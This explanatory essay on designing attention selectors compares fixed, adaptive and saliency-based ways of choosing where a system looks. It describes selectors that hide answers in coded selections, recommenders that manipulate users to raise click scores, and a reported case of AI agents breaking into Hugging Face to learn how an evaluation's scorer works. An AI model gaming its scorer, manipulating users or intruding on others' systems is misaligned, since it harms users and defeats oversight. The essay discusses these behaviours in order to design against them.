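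A web search sends words to another company, and those words may be private. Jason Packer, a consultant, found about 200 entries resembling ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, which shows website owners the searches that led to their pages. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* describes some of them as very personal. Packer and Slobodan Manić concluded from tests that some ChatGPT sessions had sent users' prompts to Google as searches with a web address attached to the front. By their account, reported in TechSpot, Google split the address into search terms, so the prompts appeared in the consoles of sites that ranked highly for those terms. OpenAI did not directly confirm the problem but said it had fixed an error.

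The people affected were the users whose words strangers could read. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any score depended on those strangers, so the exposure looks like a pure side effect. The incentive test would not have flagged it, so a designer would have had to look for it separately.

A query that only reads data can still leave a log. Web standards treat some requests as "safe", including the ordinary request that fetches a page. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a safe request is read-only in meaning. The sender doesn't ask for any change, but the server may still log the request or keep statistics. Usually the only effect is a slightly longer log for the server's owner. But suppose a shop's software raises prices when it receives many queries about a product. A selector that keeps checking the price would then drive it up, and other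 customers would pay more. If the selector's score depends on the price it finds, its choice of what to check would also affect its score through the log.

A camera's subjects can react to being watched. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers in a Brazilian intensive care unit recorded staff cleaning their hands at 56.3% of opportunities in one phase of the study and 64.7% in another. When no human observer was present, an electronic counter recorded 40.3%. The counter ran at all hours, so differences between shifts may explain part of the gap. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites an earlier study with a larger difference, in which staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour when watched and 8 times when not.

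Here, being watched affects the staff and their patients, probably for the better. But the same reaction could reward a selector for being noticed. For example, a camera system might be scored on how well it predicts whether each person will clean their hands. Using the study's figures, if it always predicted the more common outcome, it would be right about 60% of the time with unwatched staff and 65% with watched staff. This would give the system a small, unintended incentive to influence people.

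Sensors built to be unobtrusive can also have this effect. Camera traps, which wildlife researchers use to photograph passing animals automatically, emit faint sounds and infrared light. In *Are we getting the full picture?*, most individuals of all four predator species studied noticed the traps and responded. Some wild dogs stopped, looked at the camera and turned back, while feral cats often walked up to it. *Camera Traps Can Be Heard and Seen by Animals* argues that such reactions may matter little in some studies but are a serious problem for population estimates that assume animals stay equally easy to detect.

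### What a selector over stored data can still steer

In the stored-image diagram, the choice of crop still affects the answer, which in turn affects the score. A selector can exploit this chain by supplying good evidence, but also in other ways.

In *selective rationalization*, for example, a selector picks a few words from a text and a second network classifies the text using only those words. Developers hoped the chosen words would explain the classification. But the two networks train together for accuracy, and *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes how the selector could pick a comma for every text in one class and a full stop for every text in the other. The classifier would learn this code and get every answer right without seeing anything relevant.

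*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an even simpler code, in which the selector picks the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. A sufficiently powerful selector can make the decision itself and encode it in what it selects. If the downstream model can identify which of 64 equally available cells the selector chose, each look can carry 6 bits, whatever the cell contains, while a two-way classification needs only one bit.

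Both codes are made-up examples, but *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying problem as persistent and reviews several attempts to fix it. One adds another predictor that reads the words the selector left out. Another gives the main predictor some information from the full text. The 2019 paper's remedy adds a competing selector that tries to make texts of the wrong class look like the right one. Since any text contains commas, the competing selector can easily copy a punctuation code, and the code stops being useful. The 2025 paper notes that recent experiments with pre-trained language models still produced poor selections.

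A selector can use any of these codes without planning, because a single selection can carry the message. They are a problem of steering more than of agency, so restricting the selector's planning horizon would not prevent them. A selector that did plan could also arrange several looks to lead the downstream model toward a particular conclusion.

Selecting from stored data can also affect the world outside the computer if a person reads the result. Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is a recommender that chooses which stored posts to show a user and is scored on clicks. Its choice leaves the posts unchanged, but reading them may shift the user's opinions and therefore what they click. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could score better by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

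Their solution is to change the score so that the recommender gets credit for the clicks a separately trained model predicts. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't raise the score, as long as the model reflects the user's original opinions. One way to ensure this is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

The same problem can arise with a selector that picks passages from a medical record for a summary. The selector doesn't change the record, but its choices may still harm the patient. A designer who relies on the data being stored therefore also needs to check how the summary is used.

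### When physical sensing is harmless

Conversely, many sensors that move are less worrying than a recommender. If a camera in an empty warehouse can only turn through 90 degrees, the worst it could do is miss something, even if it planned twenty looks ahead. Its small range limits what it can reach, and a motor can always return it to its starting angle.

Whether a look can be undone depends on what it affects, as well as on the sensor. A robot can usually put back a Lego block it has moved, but it can't undo pushing a glass off a table. Switching off a camera trap doesn't bring back a wild dog that it has scared off the trail. Information is especially hard to take back, since deleting a log doesn't help once a stranger has read it.

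Designers can also penalize the selector for its effects, as *Active Visual Perception* does for motion, energy use, communication and safety risks. This discourages careless observations, but a sufficiently valuable observation will outweigh any finite penalty. A mechanical stop that keeps an arm away from the shelf works however valuable the observation would be, so it is probably the better choice where the possible damage is serious.

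Changing the world doesn't require much foresight either. In Bohg and colleagues' survey, most of the robots that choose their own pushes to tell objects apart do so greedily, considering only the next push. Such a robot physically disturbs its surroundings but is not very agentic. A model that plans a long series of image crops is more agentic, even though it has less direct effect on the world.

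A system's range of actions is hardest to limit when it has network access, because contacting a live service can mean anything from loading a page to breaking in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the AI evaluation group METR, found that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand an evaluation's scorer. These agents were far more capable than any crop selector, but the case shows that a search for information can itself be a reason to act on someone else's systems, even for agents that don't seek knowledge for its own sake. A small range of actions is also not enough if a planner elsewhere in the system directs the sensor.

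Some live sensing can be turned into attention over stored data. For example, a system could download a set of web pages on a fixed schedule and let the selector choose only among the copies. The sites would receive the same requests whatever the selector chose, so its choices could not affect the sites through those requests. However, the copies would go out of date, and the system would have to record much that it never examined.

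## When can a fixed or exhaustive scan replace choosing where to look?

A program that downloads the same web pages every night follows a fixed scan, in which every look is decided in advance. This design restricts a selector more than any other option because it leaves nothing to select. The usual drawback is that the system looks in many places that turn out to be empty. This drawback can be severe or absent, depending on which looks the equipment permits and how much one result helps in choosing where to look next.

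### Kinds of fixed scan

A *raster scan* visits every position row by row. *Tiling* cuts an image into crops that don't overlap and processes each one, so an 8,000 × 8,000 pixel image gives 64 tiles of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. Because a tile's edge can cut an object in two, some detectors use a *sliding window*, which moves by less than its own width. With steps of 500 pixels in each direction, the same image takes 15 × 15 = 225 windows, and any object up to 500 pixels across fits entirely inside at least one of them. A fixed scan can also be partial, such as one that keeps every thirtieth frame of a video.

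A *random scan* draws each location from a distribution the designer chose. It still counts as fixed because the draws don't depend on what earlier looks returned, so the system could make them all before the first look.

Language models have their own versions. In *dense attention*, the standard form, each token reads every earlier token. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that means about 8.2 billion comparisons per attention head in every layer. If each token reads only the latest 512, the number falls to about 66 million, which is 125 times fewer. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe several fixed patterns that add some long-range links to such a window:

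- Longformer adds a few global tokens that can read the whole text and that every other token can read.
- BigBird adds random links as well.
- LongNet spaces its links further apart as the distance grows.
- StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a recent window, and cannot retrieve anything from the middle.

Tan and colleagues distinguish *access*, or which stored items a token may use, from *readout*, or how much weight each item gets. Dense attention is exhaustive only in access. A fixed pattern settles access, but the weights still depend on content, and the network learns them from its task. Jenner and colleagues' chess network can read all 64 squares of the board in every layer, but one of its attention heads took part in look-ahead. Exhaustive access therefore removes the component that selects what to read, but the network doing the reading can still plan.

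### What a fixed schedule removes and what it leaves

In a fixed scan, earlier observations cannot change where the system looks next, however capable the rest of the system is. There is therefore no run-time policy for choosing looks that could contain a plan.

This also rules out the punctuation codes described in the previous section, because a choice that is the same for every input carries no information about the input.

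A fixed schedule may still come from a planner. A designer or a training process could compare thousands of camera schedules and keep the one that leads to the highest task reward. If that schedule happens to point the camera away from a loading bay whenever a delivery arrives, it favours an outcome over many steps, even though the camera makes no decisions. The optimisation took place before the schedule was fixed, so it can no longer respond to events.

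A schedule can also change the world without observing it, as Erdmann and Mason's tray-tilting program does. A fixed sequence is therefore much more reassuring in a system that reads stored images than in a machine that moves objects when it senses them.

The restriction also has to cover the whole system. If another component can start the scan, skip part of it or switch schedules, observations can influence later looks through that component.

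### Six looks, 14 or 63

The 64-cell grid shows how much the permitted looks matter. Suppose the system has to name the object's cell with certainty.

If a look may cover any set of cells, a fixed schedule can guarantee finding an object in as few looks as any adaptive search. For example, 64 cells can be numbered from 0 to 63, with each number written as six binary digits. The first look covers the 32 cells whose first digit is 1, the second covers the 32 cells whose second digit is 1, and so on. An object in cell 37, which is 100101 in binary, gives the answers yes, no, no, yes, no, yes, which match the digits of its cell number. No adaptive search can guarantee success in fewer than six looks, because five yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 cells.

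Under the original rules, a look covers either one cell or one block of eight. An adaptive search can check the blocks in turn. After seven misses the object must be in the eighth block, so finding the block takes at most seven looks. Finding the cell within it takes at most seven more, for a total of 14. No search can guarantee fewer. In the worst case every look misses, and the search then needs at least one look to rule out each of the seven blocks without the object, plus a separate look for each of the seven empty cells in the object's block, since a look at that whole block would have been a hit.

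A fixed schedule needs 63 looks:

1. Two cells in the same block give the same answer to every block look, so only a look at one of the two cells can tell them apart.
2. The schedule can therefore leave at most one cell unchecked in each block, which takes 8 × 7 = 56 single-cell looks.
3. If all 56 miss, eight candidates remain, one in each block. Telling these apart takes seven more looks, whether at cells or at blocks.

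Checking the cells one by one also takes 63 looks, so being allowed to look at whole blocks doesn't help a fixed schedule. It doesn't help when only a few looks are allowed either. Each fixed look can split off at most one more group of cells, so eight looks produce at most nine distinguishable results. A fixed schedule of eight looks therefore gives the right answer in at most 9 of 64 cases, compared with 37 for the adaptive search in the earlier example.

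A stopping rule closes part of the gap. If the one-by-one scan stops as soon as the answer is determined, it takes about 32.5 looks on average, compared with 8.75 for the adaptive search. Observations then determine whether the scan continues but not where it looks next, which leaves little room for a plan.

Real sensors are often closer to the restricted case. *Constrained adaptive sensing* (2015) points out that existing adaptive methods assume a sensor can take any weighted combination of measurements, but most real devices, such as MRI scanners, can take only certain ones.

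### When the results cannot improve the schedule

The binary schedule loses nothing because either result halves the number of candidates at each step. But looking at a single block leaves 3 bits of uncertainty after a hit and log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8 bits after a miss.

Suppose the uncertainty left after a set of looks depends only on which looks were taken, not on what they returned. The designer can then calculate beforehand how much uncertainty each set would leave and pick the best one. An adaptive search can't beat that set, because every branch of the search also ends in a set the designer could have picked.

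Measurements with Gaussian (normally distributed) errors have this property. If the uncertainty about a temperature has variance P and the thermometer's error has variance R, the variance after one reading is

PR / (P + R).

The formula for the remaining variance doesn't include the value of the reading, so the designer can plan the order of readings before taking any. For example, if two tanks' temperatures have variances of 4 and 1, and the thermometer has an error variance of 1, one reading would lower the first tank's variance from 4 to 0.8, or the second's from 1 to 0.5. The first reading should therefore go to the first tank. The next should go to the second tank, where it would lower the variance by 0.5, while another reading of the first would lower it by only 0.36.

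Meier, Peschon and Dressler showed in 1967 that the same holds when the quantities change over time and a controller acts on them. Andersland (1995), in *On the optimality of open-loop LQG measurement scheduling*, proved it more directly. If the system is linear, its noise is Gaussian with known variances, and the penalty for errors grows with their square, then the best schedule is *open-loop*, meaning that it doesn't depend on the measurement results. If the designer also adds a penalty for each measurement, the best trade-off between accuracy and those penalties can still be computed in advance.

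A similar result applies to maps. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of something that varies over space, such as the temperature along a river, in which nearby points tend to have similar values. If the designer already knows how quickly this similarity fades with distance and how noisy the sensors are, the uncertainty at any unmeasured point depends only on where the sensors are. Krause and Guestrin (2007), in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, find that when these parameters are known, choosing locations based on earlier measurements does no better than using a set specified beforehand. When the parameters are unknown, early readings can show that the temperature changes more sharply than expected, so it makes sense to place later readings closer together.

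Many sensors don't meet these conditions. A camera usually locates a nearby object more precisely than a distant one. Its error therefore depends on the position it is measuring, so the best next look depends on earlier results.

### How much adaptation can add

Even where results matter, they may not matter much. The *adaptivity gap* is the value of the best adaptive strategy divided by the value of the best fixed one. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, prove that for a large class of problems it is at most

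e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.58,

so some fixed schedule always achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive value. Their proof requires four conditions:

- The results of different looks are independent.
- An extra look never lowers the value.
- Returns diminish, so a look adds less when the system has already made others. Mathematicians call such a value function *submodular*.
- The permitted sets of looks form a *matroid*, a structure that includes rules such as "any ten looks" or "at most one look in each region".

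One application is environmental monitoring with sensors that may turn out to be faulty. If faults are independent, knowing that one sensor works doesn't help predict whether the next one will, and each additional sensor adds less to the map than the one before.

The grid breaks two of the conditions. A hit in one block rules out the other seven, so the results aren't independent. Looking at a block also makes later looks at its cells more valuable. With eight looks, the adaptive search succeeds about 4.1 times as often as the best fixed schedule.

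Some bounds still hold under looser rules about which looks are permitted. Under otherwise similar conditions, *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) gives a gap of exactly 2 when the only requirement on permitted sequences is that the system may stop them early, as with a drone that can fly a limited distance. The proof builds a fixed schedule by following the best adaptive strategy's decision tree with simulated answers, drawn at random with the right probabilities, and scheduling every look along that path. On average, this schedule achieves at least half the adaptive value.

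The dry run is also an example of a fixed schedule that a planner has written. If the adaptive strategy favoured looks that kept a particular door out of view, the schedule would tend to do so too, but it would be easier to inspect. Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016) prove constant gaps for related problems in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, and note that fixed strategies are easier to find and to represent. A fixed schedule of eight looks has eight entries, whereas a complete adaptive strategy for eight yes-or-no looks has to specify up to 255 choices. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh observe that waiting for each result can be very costly, and fixed looks can avoid that wait by running at the same time.

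The gap between fixed and adaptive looking is not always small. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that it can be unbounded if an extra look can lower the value. They also cite work on problems where the aim is to reach a target using as few resources as possible, for which the gap may not be constant. Finding the object with certainty is a problem of this second kind. In a grid with n blocks of n cells, it takes n² − 1 fixed looks or 2(n − 1) adaptive ones, a ratio of (n + 1)/2. The ratio is 4.5 for 8 blocks and 50.5 for 100, so a fixed schedule that is only wasteful on a small problem may be unusable on a large one.

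### Faint signals in large searches

The grid assumes perfect observations. In many real searches, a few faint signals are scattered among a very large number of empty places, and a single reading is unreliable.

It seems obvious that adaptation should help here, because a fixed scan spends most of its effort on places that contain nothing. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, call this a "folk theorem" and prove that it is false in general. In their setting, each measurement is a weighted sum over all n places plus noise of variance σ², with a limit on the total strength of the weights. The fixed method uses random weights. If k places contain a signal and the system takes m measurements, where m is large enough, the fixed method's average squared error is at most

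C · (k/m) · σ² · log n,

where C is a constant. For certain signals, no adaptive strategy can get its error below about one seventh of (k/m)σ².

Suppose 10 places out of 10,000 contain a signal. If a strategy could find them with half its measurements and use the other half on those places alone, its error would be about (k/m)σ²/500. The theorem shows that no strategy can achieve this in general. Ignoring constant factors, adaptive measurements can improve on the best fixed ones by at most a logarithmic factor, here about ln 1,000 ≈ 7. The difficult signals are so faint that a strategy uses up its measurements before locating them. Stronger signals can be found early, and Arias-Castro and colleagues agree that adaptation may then greatly reduce the error.

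Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in *Distilled Sensing*, describe a case in which adaptation clearly helps. Their sensor measures places individually, and it can measure some more precisely than others as long as the total precision stays within a budget. It works in rounds:

1. Spend part of the budget on a crude measurement of every place.
2. Drop every place with a negative reading. The signals are positive, so this removes about half of the empty places and very few of the others.
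3. Share the next part of the budget among the places that remain, and repeat.

Distilled sensing searches a million places in six rounds. Each round covers roughly half as many places as the last, so measurements can become more precise. In Haupt and colleagues' analysis, the signal strength a fixed scan needs grows in proportion to √(log p), where p is the number of places. With a thousand signals among a million places, their formula gives about 3.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. Distilled sensing can detect whether any signal is present once the strength passes a constant that doesn't depend on p. In their proof, that constant is at least about 3.5 however the budget is split, so the guarantee matters most for very large searches.

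These two results are more compatible than they appear. A signal's power is the square of its strength, so distilled sensing reduces the power required by a factor that grows like log p, which is roughly the improvement that Arias-Castro and colleagues leave open. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) finds that a modified version of distilled sensing is nearly optimal for detecting whether a signal is present, so more elaborate strategies could improve on it only slightly for that task.

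Distilled sensing is adaptive but hardly agentic. It keeps the positive readings and drops the rest, without using a learned policy or calculating the results of later rounds. A designer who finds that a fixed scan uses too many resources could therefore try a simple hand-written rule before training a selector.

### Fixed patterns in current language models

Language models provide a large practical test, because their developers have tried fixed patterns, dense attention and learned selection on the same tasks.

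A purely fixed window performs much worse than dense attention on long texts. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) replaces dense attention in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with windows of various sizes. With a 512-token window, the model's score falls from 98.6 to 22.7 on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding planted facts in long texts. On BABILong, which tests reasoning over facts scattered through a text of 8,000 tokens, it falls from 62.2 to 43.6. This window still had the best average among the methods with a fixed amount of memory. Information can travel further than the window because each layer passes on what the layer below has gathered, but a planted fact is easily lost in the process.

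Some of that loss may come from converting a model that originally learned with dense attention. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) avoids this problem by training models with the restriction in place. Each token can read a limited number of others. A fixed rule fills part of this budget with the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and a learned indexer chooses the rest. The developers varied the fixed share while training on texts of 128,000 tokens:

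| Fixed share of the budget | Result |
|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | Training loss almost the same as with dense attention |
| 100% | Clearly higher loss, so the developers abandoned it |

They settled on 50%, which also matched dense attention on HELMET, a set of tests for long texts. So fixed rules can make most of the selections without much harm, but the last quarter of the budget seems to contribute something that fixed rules cannot. This is probably because the nearest tokens are usually the most useful, while the rare distant fact could be anywhere.

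Another option is to combine fixed windows with exhaustive reading (dense attention). *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model that alternates the two layer by layer and loses 30.35 points on RULER at 128,000 tokens. Searching for the layers that most need dense attention narrows the gap substantially. The resulting pattern is fixed at run time, although an optimiser chose it for its effect on performance. The developers preferred a learned indexer, which they describe as lossless.

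Fixed access is still competitive. Tan and colleagues list the attention designs of eleven high-performing models with public weights, as of September 2026. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses sliding windows in 60 layers and dense attention in 10, and K2-Horizon uses dense attention throughout, so neither has a component that selects which tokens to read. Three others, Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models, combine dense attention with recurrent layers, which compress earlier tokens into a running summary. The remaining six select tokens or blocks by their content.

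Tan and colleagues caution that scores also depend on size, training and much else, so the list can't show which design is best, but it shows that a developer can build a leading open model without a learned token selector. The drawback is computation, because ten of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 70 layers are dense and the number of comparisons they make grows with the square of the text's length. On very long texts, the model still makes only about a seventh as many comparisons as an all-dense model of the same depth would.

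### What a fixed or random scan can guarantee

If a complete scan takes T seconds and then repeats, it visits every location at least once in any period of T seconds. The sensor will pass over anything that stays in one place for that long. This follows from the schedule alone, so it holds for every scene without testing, including scenes unlike any training data. A learned policy doesn't guarantee this by default. It may find every pedestrian in testing and still regularly skip one corner of the image.

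A fixed scan is guaranteed to find an object only if the object stays still. A thief who knows the order of a camera's sweep can avoid detection by always standing where the camera has just been. A random scan prevents this but can't guarantee detection. If the sensor checks one of the 64 cells every second, each chosen at random, an object remains undetected after n seconds with probability (63/64)ⁿ. After five minutes that is 0.9%. A raster scan would find a stationary object in at most 64 seconds, but the random scan's probability holds however the object moves, provided that the draws can't be predicted.

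*Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ancha, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to robots that must avoid obstacles. A *light curtain* is a depth sensor that combines a moving sheet of laser light with a camera. It costs much less than lidar, the usual laser scanner for robots, and has a higher resolution. But it detects only objects that touch a chosen surface, the curtain, so the system has to decide where to put it.

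Their program builds a curtain from left to right, choosing each point at random from those the laser's mirror can reach in time. For an object of a given shape and position, they can calculate the exact chance that a random curtain will detect it. From any point, that chance is 1 if the point itself detects the object. Otherwise it is the average of the chances from the possible next points, weighted by how likely the program is to choose each one. Working backwards from the last column, they can calculate the chance for the whole curtain in about 0.8 seconds.

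If one curtain detects the object with probability p, then n independent curtains detect it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For average-sized objects of every class in KITTI, a standard driving dataset, four random curtains gave at least a 90% chance of detection. By this formula, each curtain needs about a 44% chance of detecting the object for four to reach 90%. Four curtains take about 67 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves one metre.

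The guarantee applies only to objects of the assumed size, so a small child may be harder to detect than the average pedestrian, and it relies on an accurate model of the laser and camera. It also covers only detection, so a downstream planner could still respond badly to a detected obstacle.

Random curtains are inefficient at following an object once they have found it, so Ancha and colleagues also trained a network to forecast where the nearest surfaces would be at the next moment. They tested several versions in simulated city traffic. The error in the table is the Huber loss, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does.

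| Version | Error | Estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random curtains only | 0.148 | 60.7% |
| Hand-written tracking rule | 0.115 | 68.5% |
| Learned forecaster without random curtains | 0.122 | 67.5% |
| Learned forecaster with random curtains | 0.057 | 74.2% |

Random curtains gave the worst results on their own, but adding them to the forecaster more than halved its error. In one simulated scene, the forecaster missed two of three pedestrians, and the first two random curtains each found one of them.

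Ancha and colleagues say it is difficult to give theoretical guarantees for a learned forecaster. Their combined system still keeps the guarantee, because the random curtains run whatever the forecaster predicts, and any detection they make overrides the forecast. The same arrangement would limit a selector that had learned to steer. Even if a forecaster consistently moved its own curtain away from a pedestrian, it could not stop the random curtains from detecting her.

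## Can saliency that ignores the task direct attention well enough?

A fixed scan gives an empty wall as much attention as the person standing in front of it. Task-independent saliency improves on this by starting with the parts of the image that stand out most, but it uses no information about the target. It therefore works well when the target is conspicuous, but badly when the target looks ordinary or someone has made other things more conspicuous.

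### How the classic model chooses a location

Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, built a program loosely based on the early stages of vision in primates. It works in seven steps:

1. *Scales.* The program makes blurred and shrunken copies of the image, giving nine scales that run from full size down to 1/256 of the original width and height.
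2. *Features.* It measures brightness, four colours, and edges in four orientations.
3. *Centre-surround differences.* It subtracts a coarse copy from a finer one. For brightness, the result is I(c, s) = |I(c) ⊖ I(s)|, where c is the fine scale, s is the coarse scale, and ⊖ means enlarging the coarse copy to match and then subtracting point by point. A small bright spot survives in the fine copy but blurs away in the coarse one, so the difference there is large. Six pairs of scales give 6 maps for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation.
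4. *Normalisation.* It rescales each of these 42 maps to run from 0 to M, and then multiplies the map by (M − m)², where m is the average height of all its peaks except the highest.
5. *Summation.* It adds up the maps for each kind of feature, normalises the three totals, and averages them into one saliency map.
6. *Winner-take-all.* Every location in the saliency map charges a simulated neuron, and more salient locations charge faster. Attention moves to the first location that reaches a threshold, and the competition restarts.
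7. *Inhibition of return.* The program suppresses the area it has just visited for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time. A shift of attention takes only 30 to 70, so it visits several other places before it can come back.

Normalisation largely determines which features direct attention. If M is 10, a map with one peak of 10 and other peaks averaging 2 is multiplied by 64. A map whose other peaks average 9 is multiplied by 1. The program therefore favours features that stand out in one place and nearly ignores features that occur everywhere.

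In tests with artificial images, Itti and colleagues' program always went first to a bar that differed from all the others in orientation, colour, brightness or size, however many other bars there were. A red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones was much harder to find, because it didn't stand out in colour or orientation alone, and the search time grew in proportion to the number of bars. People show both patterns. The program also found traffic signs quickly in photographs, although it wasn't designed for that. But it can't detect features it doesn't measure, such as motion.

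### Improbability and surprise

Bruce and Tsotsos, in *Saliency Based on Information Maximization*, define standing out as being improbable. The saliency of a patch x is its *self-information*,

−log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the patch's features given the rest of the image. If one bar out of 64 is vertical and the others are horizontal, the vertical bar's orientation has probability 1/64, which gives 6 bits. Each horizontal bar gets only about 0.02 bits. A single image contains too little data to estimate the probability of a whole patch directly, so the program first describes each patch as a mixture of nearly independent components and multiplies their separate probabilities.

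A patch's self-information differs from its entropy. A blank patch in a photograph full of candles has very low entropy because nothing varies inside it. But its self-information is high because it is unlike everything around it, and people tend to look there.

Neither measure takes account of what the system already expects from earlier frames. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure how far new data D change an observer's beliefs about which model M describes the world:

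S(D) = Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)],

where P(M) is the belief before the data, P(M|D) is the belief afterwards, and the sum runs over all the models. (For a continuous range of models, the sum becomes an integral.) Suppose a system thinks a lamp is equally likely to be steady or blinking, and the next few frames raise its belief in blinking to 0.9. The surprise is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. Once the system is sure the lamp is blinking, further flashes bring almost no surprise. A screen of randomly coloured pixels soon becomes unsurprising too, even though each particular pattern is extremely improbable.

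Surprise is a property of data that have already arrived. A selector that predicts which observation will bring the most surprise is choosing by expected information gain, which is a different design.

### What ignoring the task removes, and what it leaves

With these measures, the selector's choice depends on the image but not on the question the system has to answer, and the selector isn't trained on the answer's score. Itti and colleagues set their program's parameters by hand, and Bruce and Tsotsos learned their components from 3,600 photographs of natural scenes without giving the program a task. Such a selector has no way to favour evidence for one answer over another, and it cannot have learned to pass coded information to the downstream model.

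The classic model doesn't plan either. Inhibition of return records only the locations the model has already attended to, so a stored image alone determines the whole sequence of locations.

A designer can easily reintroduce the task by accident. Itti and colleagues describe an extension called guided search, which uses knowledge about the target to give some features more weight. Itti and Baldi suggest that instructions could shape the observer's prior beliefs. Both ideas would probably improve performance, but they also let the task influence selection. To keep the selector independent, a designer has to fix the feature weights and priors without reference to the task.

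Using saliency as a reward rather than a ranking can also make a system agentic, even if it has no task. For example, a drone rewarded for the total surprise it registers in an hour might learn to fly at flocks of birds, because startled birds are surprising.

A pure ranking still responds to its input, so anyone who controls the input can attract the selector's attention. Itti and Baldi list "surprising advertisements" as a possible application. The normalisation step also makes it possible to hide things. If a red bag is the only red object in view, the maps that respond to red give it a large boost. Scattering other red objects around it would remove most of that boost. In tests by Itti and colleagues, noise that resembled the target's main feature had this effect, and the program selected other things first. Noise unlike that feature made little difference.

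None of this makes the selector agentic, but a planner elsewhere in the system could direct the selector's attention by moving objects or editing a document.

### Searching the 64 cells in order of saliency

Suppose the selector checks the 64 cells one at a time, starting with the most salient, and the target is among the eight most salient cells with probability 0.7. If the target is in the top eight, it is equally likely to be at any of those eight positions in the order, and the same holds for the other 56.

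- If the target is in the top eight, finding it takes (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 looks on average.
- If it is among the other 56, finding it takes (9 + 64)/2 = 36.5 looks on average.

The overall mean is

0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 36.5 = 3.15 + 10.95 = 14.1 looks.

If saliency is unrelated to the target, the search takes an average of (1 + 64)/2 = 32.5 looks, the same as scanning in a fixed order. These figures don't include the quick pass over the whole grid that produces the ranking.

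If the target is in the top eight with probability q, saliency takes 36.5 − 32q looks on average. The adaptive search that starts with whole blocks averages 8.75 looks, so saliency needs a q of about 0.87 to match it. A good ranking helps most when the system has to stop early. With a budget of eight looks and q = 0.7, saliency gives the right answer about 70% of the time, compared with 58% (37 cases in 64) for the block search.

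It is also easy to exploit in that situation. Someone who places eight decoys, each more conspicuous than the target, can use up all eight looks. If the selector instead continues through all 64 cells, decoys can delay the discovery of a stationary object but can't prevent it.

### Where people look

Human gaze offers a partial test of whether saliency is enough, since people also have to choose what to look at. Bruce and Tsotsos recorded the eye movements of 20 people who viewed 120 photographs for four seconds each. They scored each saliency map by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a place people looked at ranks above a place they didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Self-information scored 0.7288 and the classic model scored 0.7277. The choice between these definitions of saliency made almost no difference, and both left much of where people looked unexplained.

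Surprise does better on video. Itti and Baldi tracked the eye movements of eight people watching 50 clips of street scenes, television and video games. They found that 72% of rapid eye movements went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% where all four viewers of a clip agreed on a location. Surprise distinguished human gaze from random gaze nearly 20% better than a saliency measure based on outliers. But agreement between viewers doesn't show that they looked at a location because it was conspicuous. Itti and Baldi acknowledge that viewers may sometimes have agreed because only one object in the scene interested them.

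The photograph test also favoured saliency, because the viewers' only instruction was to look at the images. *Eye Guidance in Natural Vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reviews where people look when they have a task. Someone making tea looks mostly at the objects they need for the next action, often just before reaching for them, whether or not those objects stand out. The paper concludes that saliency models developed for picture viewing do not explain gaze in everyday activities.

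This result is compatible with the account in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001), in which image-driven and voluntary attention can operate in parallel. Task-independent saliency covers only image-driven attention.

Even when people are just viewing a scene, meaning may draw their gaze more than contrast does. In *Meaning-Based Guidance of Attention in Scenes as Revealed by Meaning Maps*, Henderson and Hayes (2017) cut photographs into small patches and asked people to rate how informative or recognisable each patch was. Maps made from these ratings predicted gaze better than a saliency map did, and saliency added little beyond the ratings.

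Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021) dispute the interpretation. They found that a neural network trained to predict gaze outperformed the meaning maps. People also looked more at objects that were out of place in a scene than at objects that belonged there, but neither the meaning maps nor the network predicted this difference. The ratings may therefore reflect complex visual features that usually accompany meaning. These results don't support relying on simple contrast, however, because the network was trained on records of where people look, so it had probably learned some of what interests them.

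A machine doesn't have to look where people look, so the more direct test is whether a system still gets the right answer after a selector that ignores the task has discarded most of the input.

### Discarding most of an image before the question

Vision-language models provide that test. LLaVA-1.5, an open model often used in these experiments, turns each image into 576 visual tokens. *Visual token pruning* keeps some of them and drops or merges the rest to save computation in the language model.

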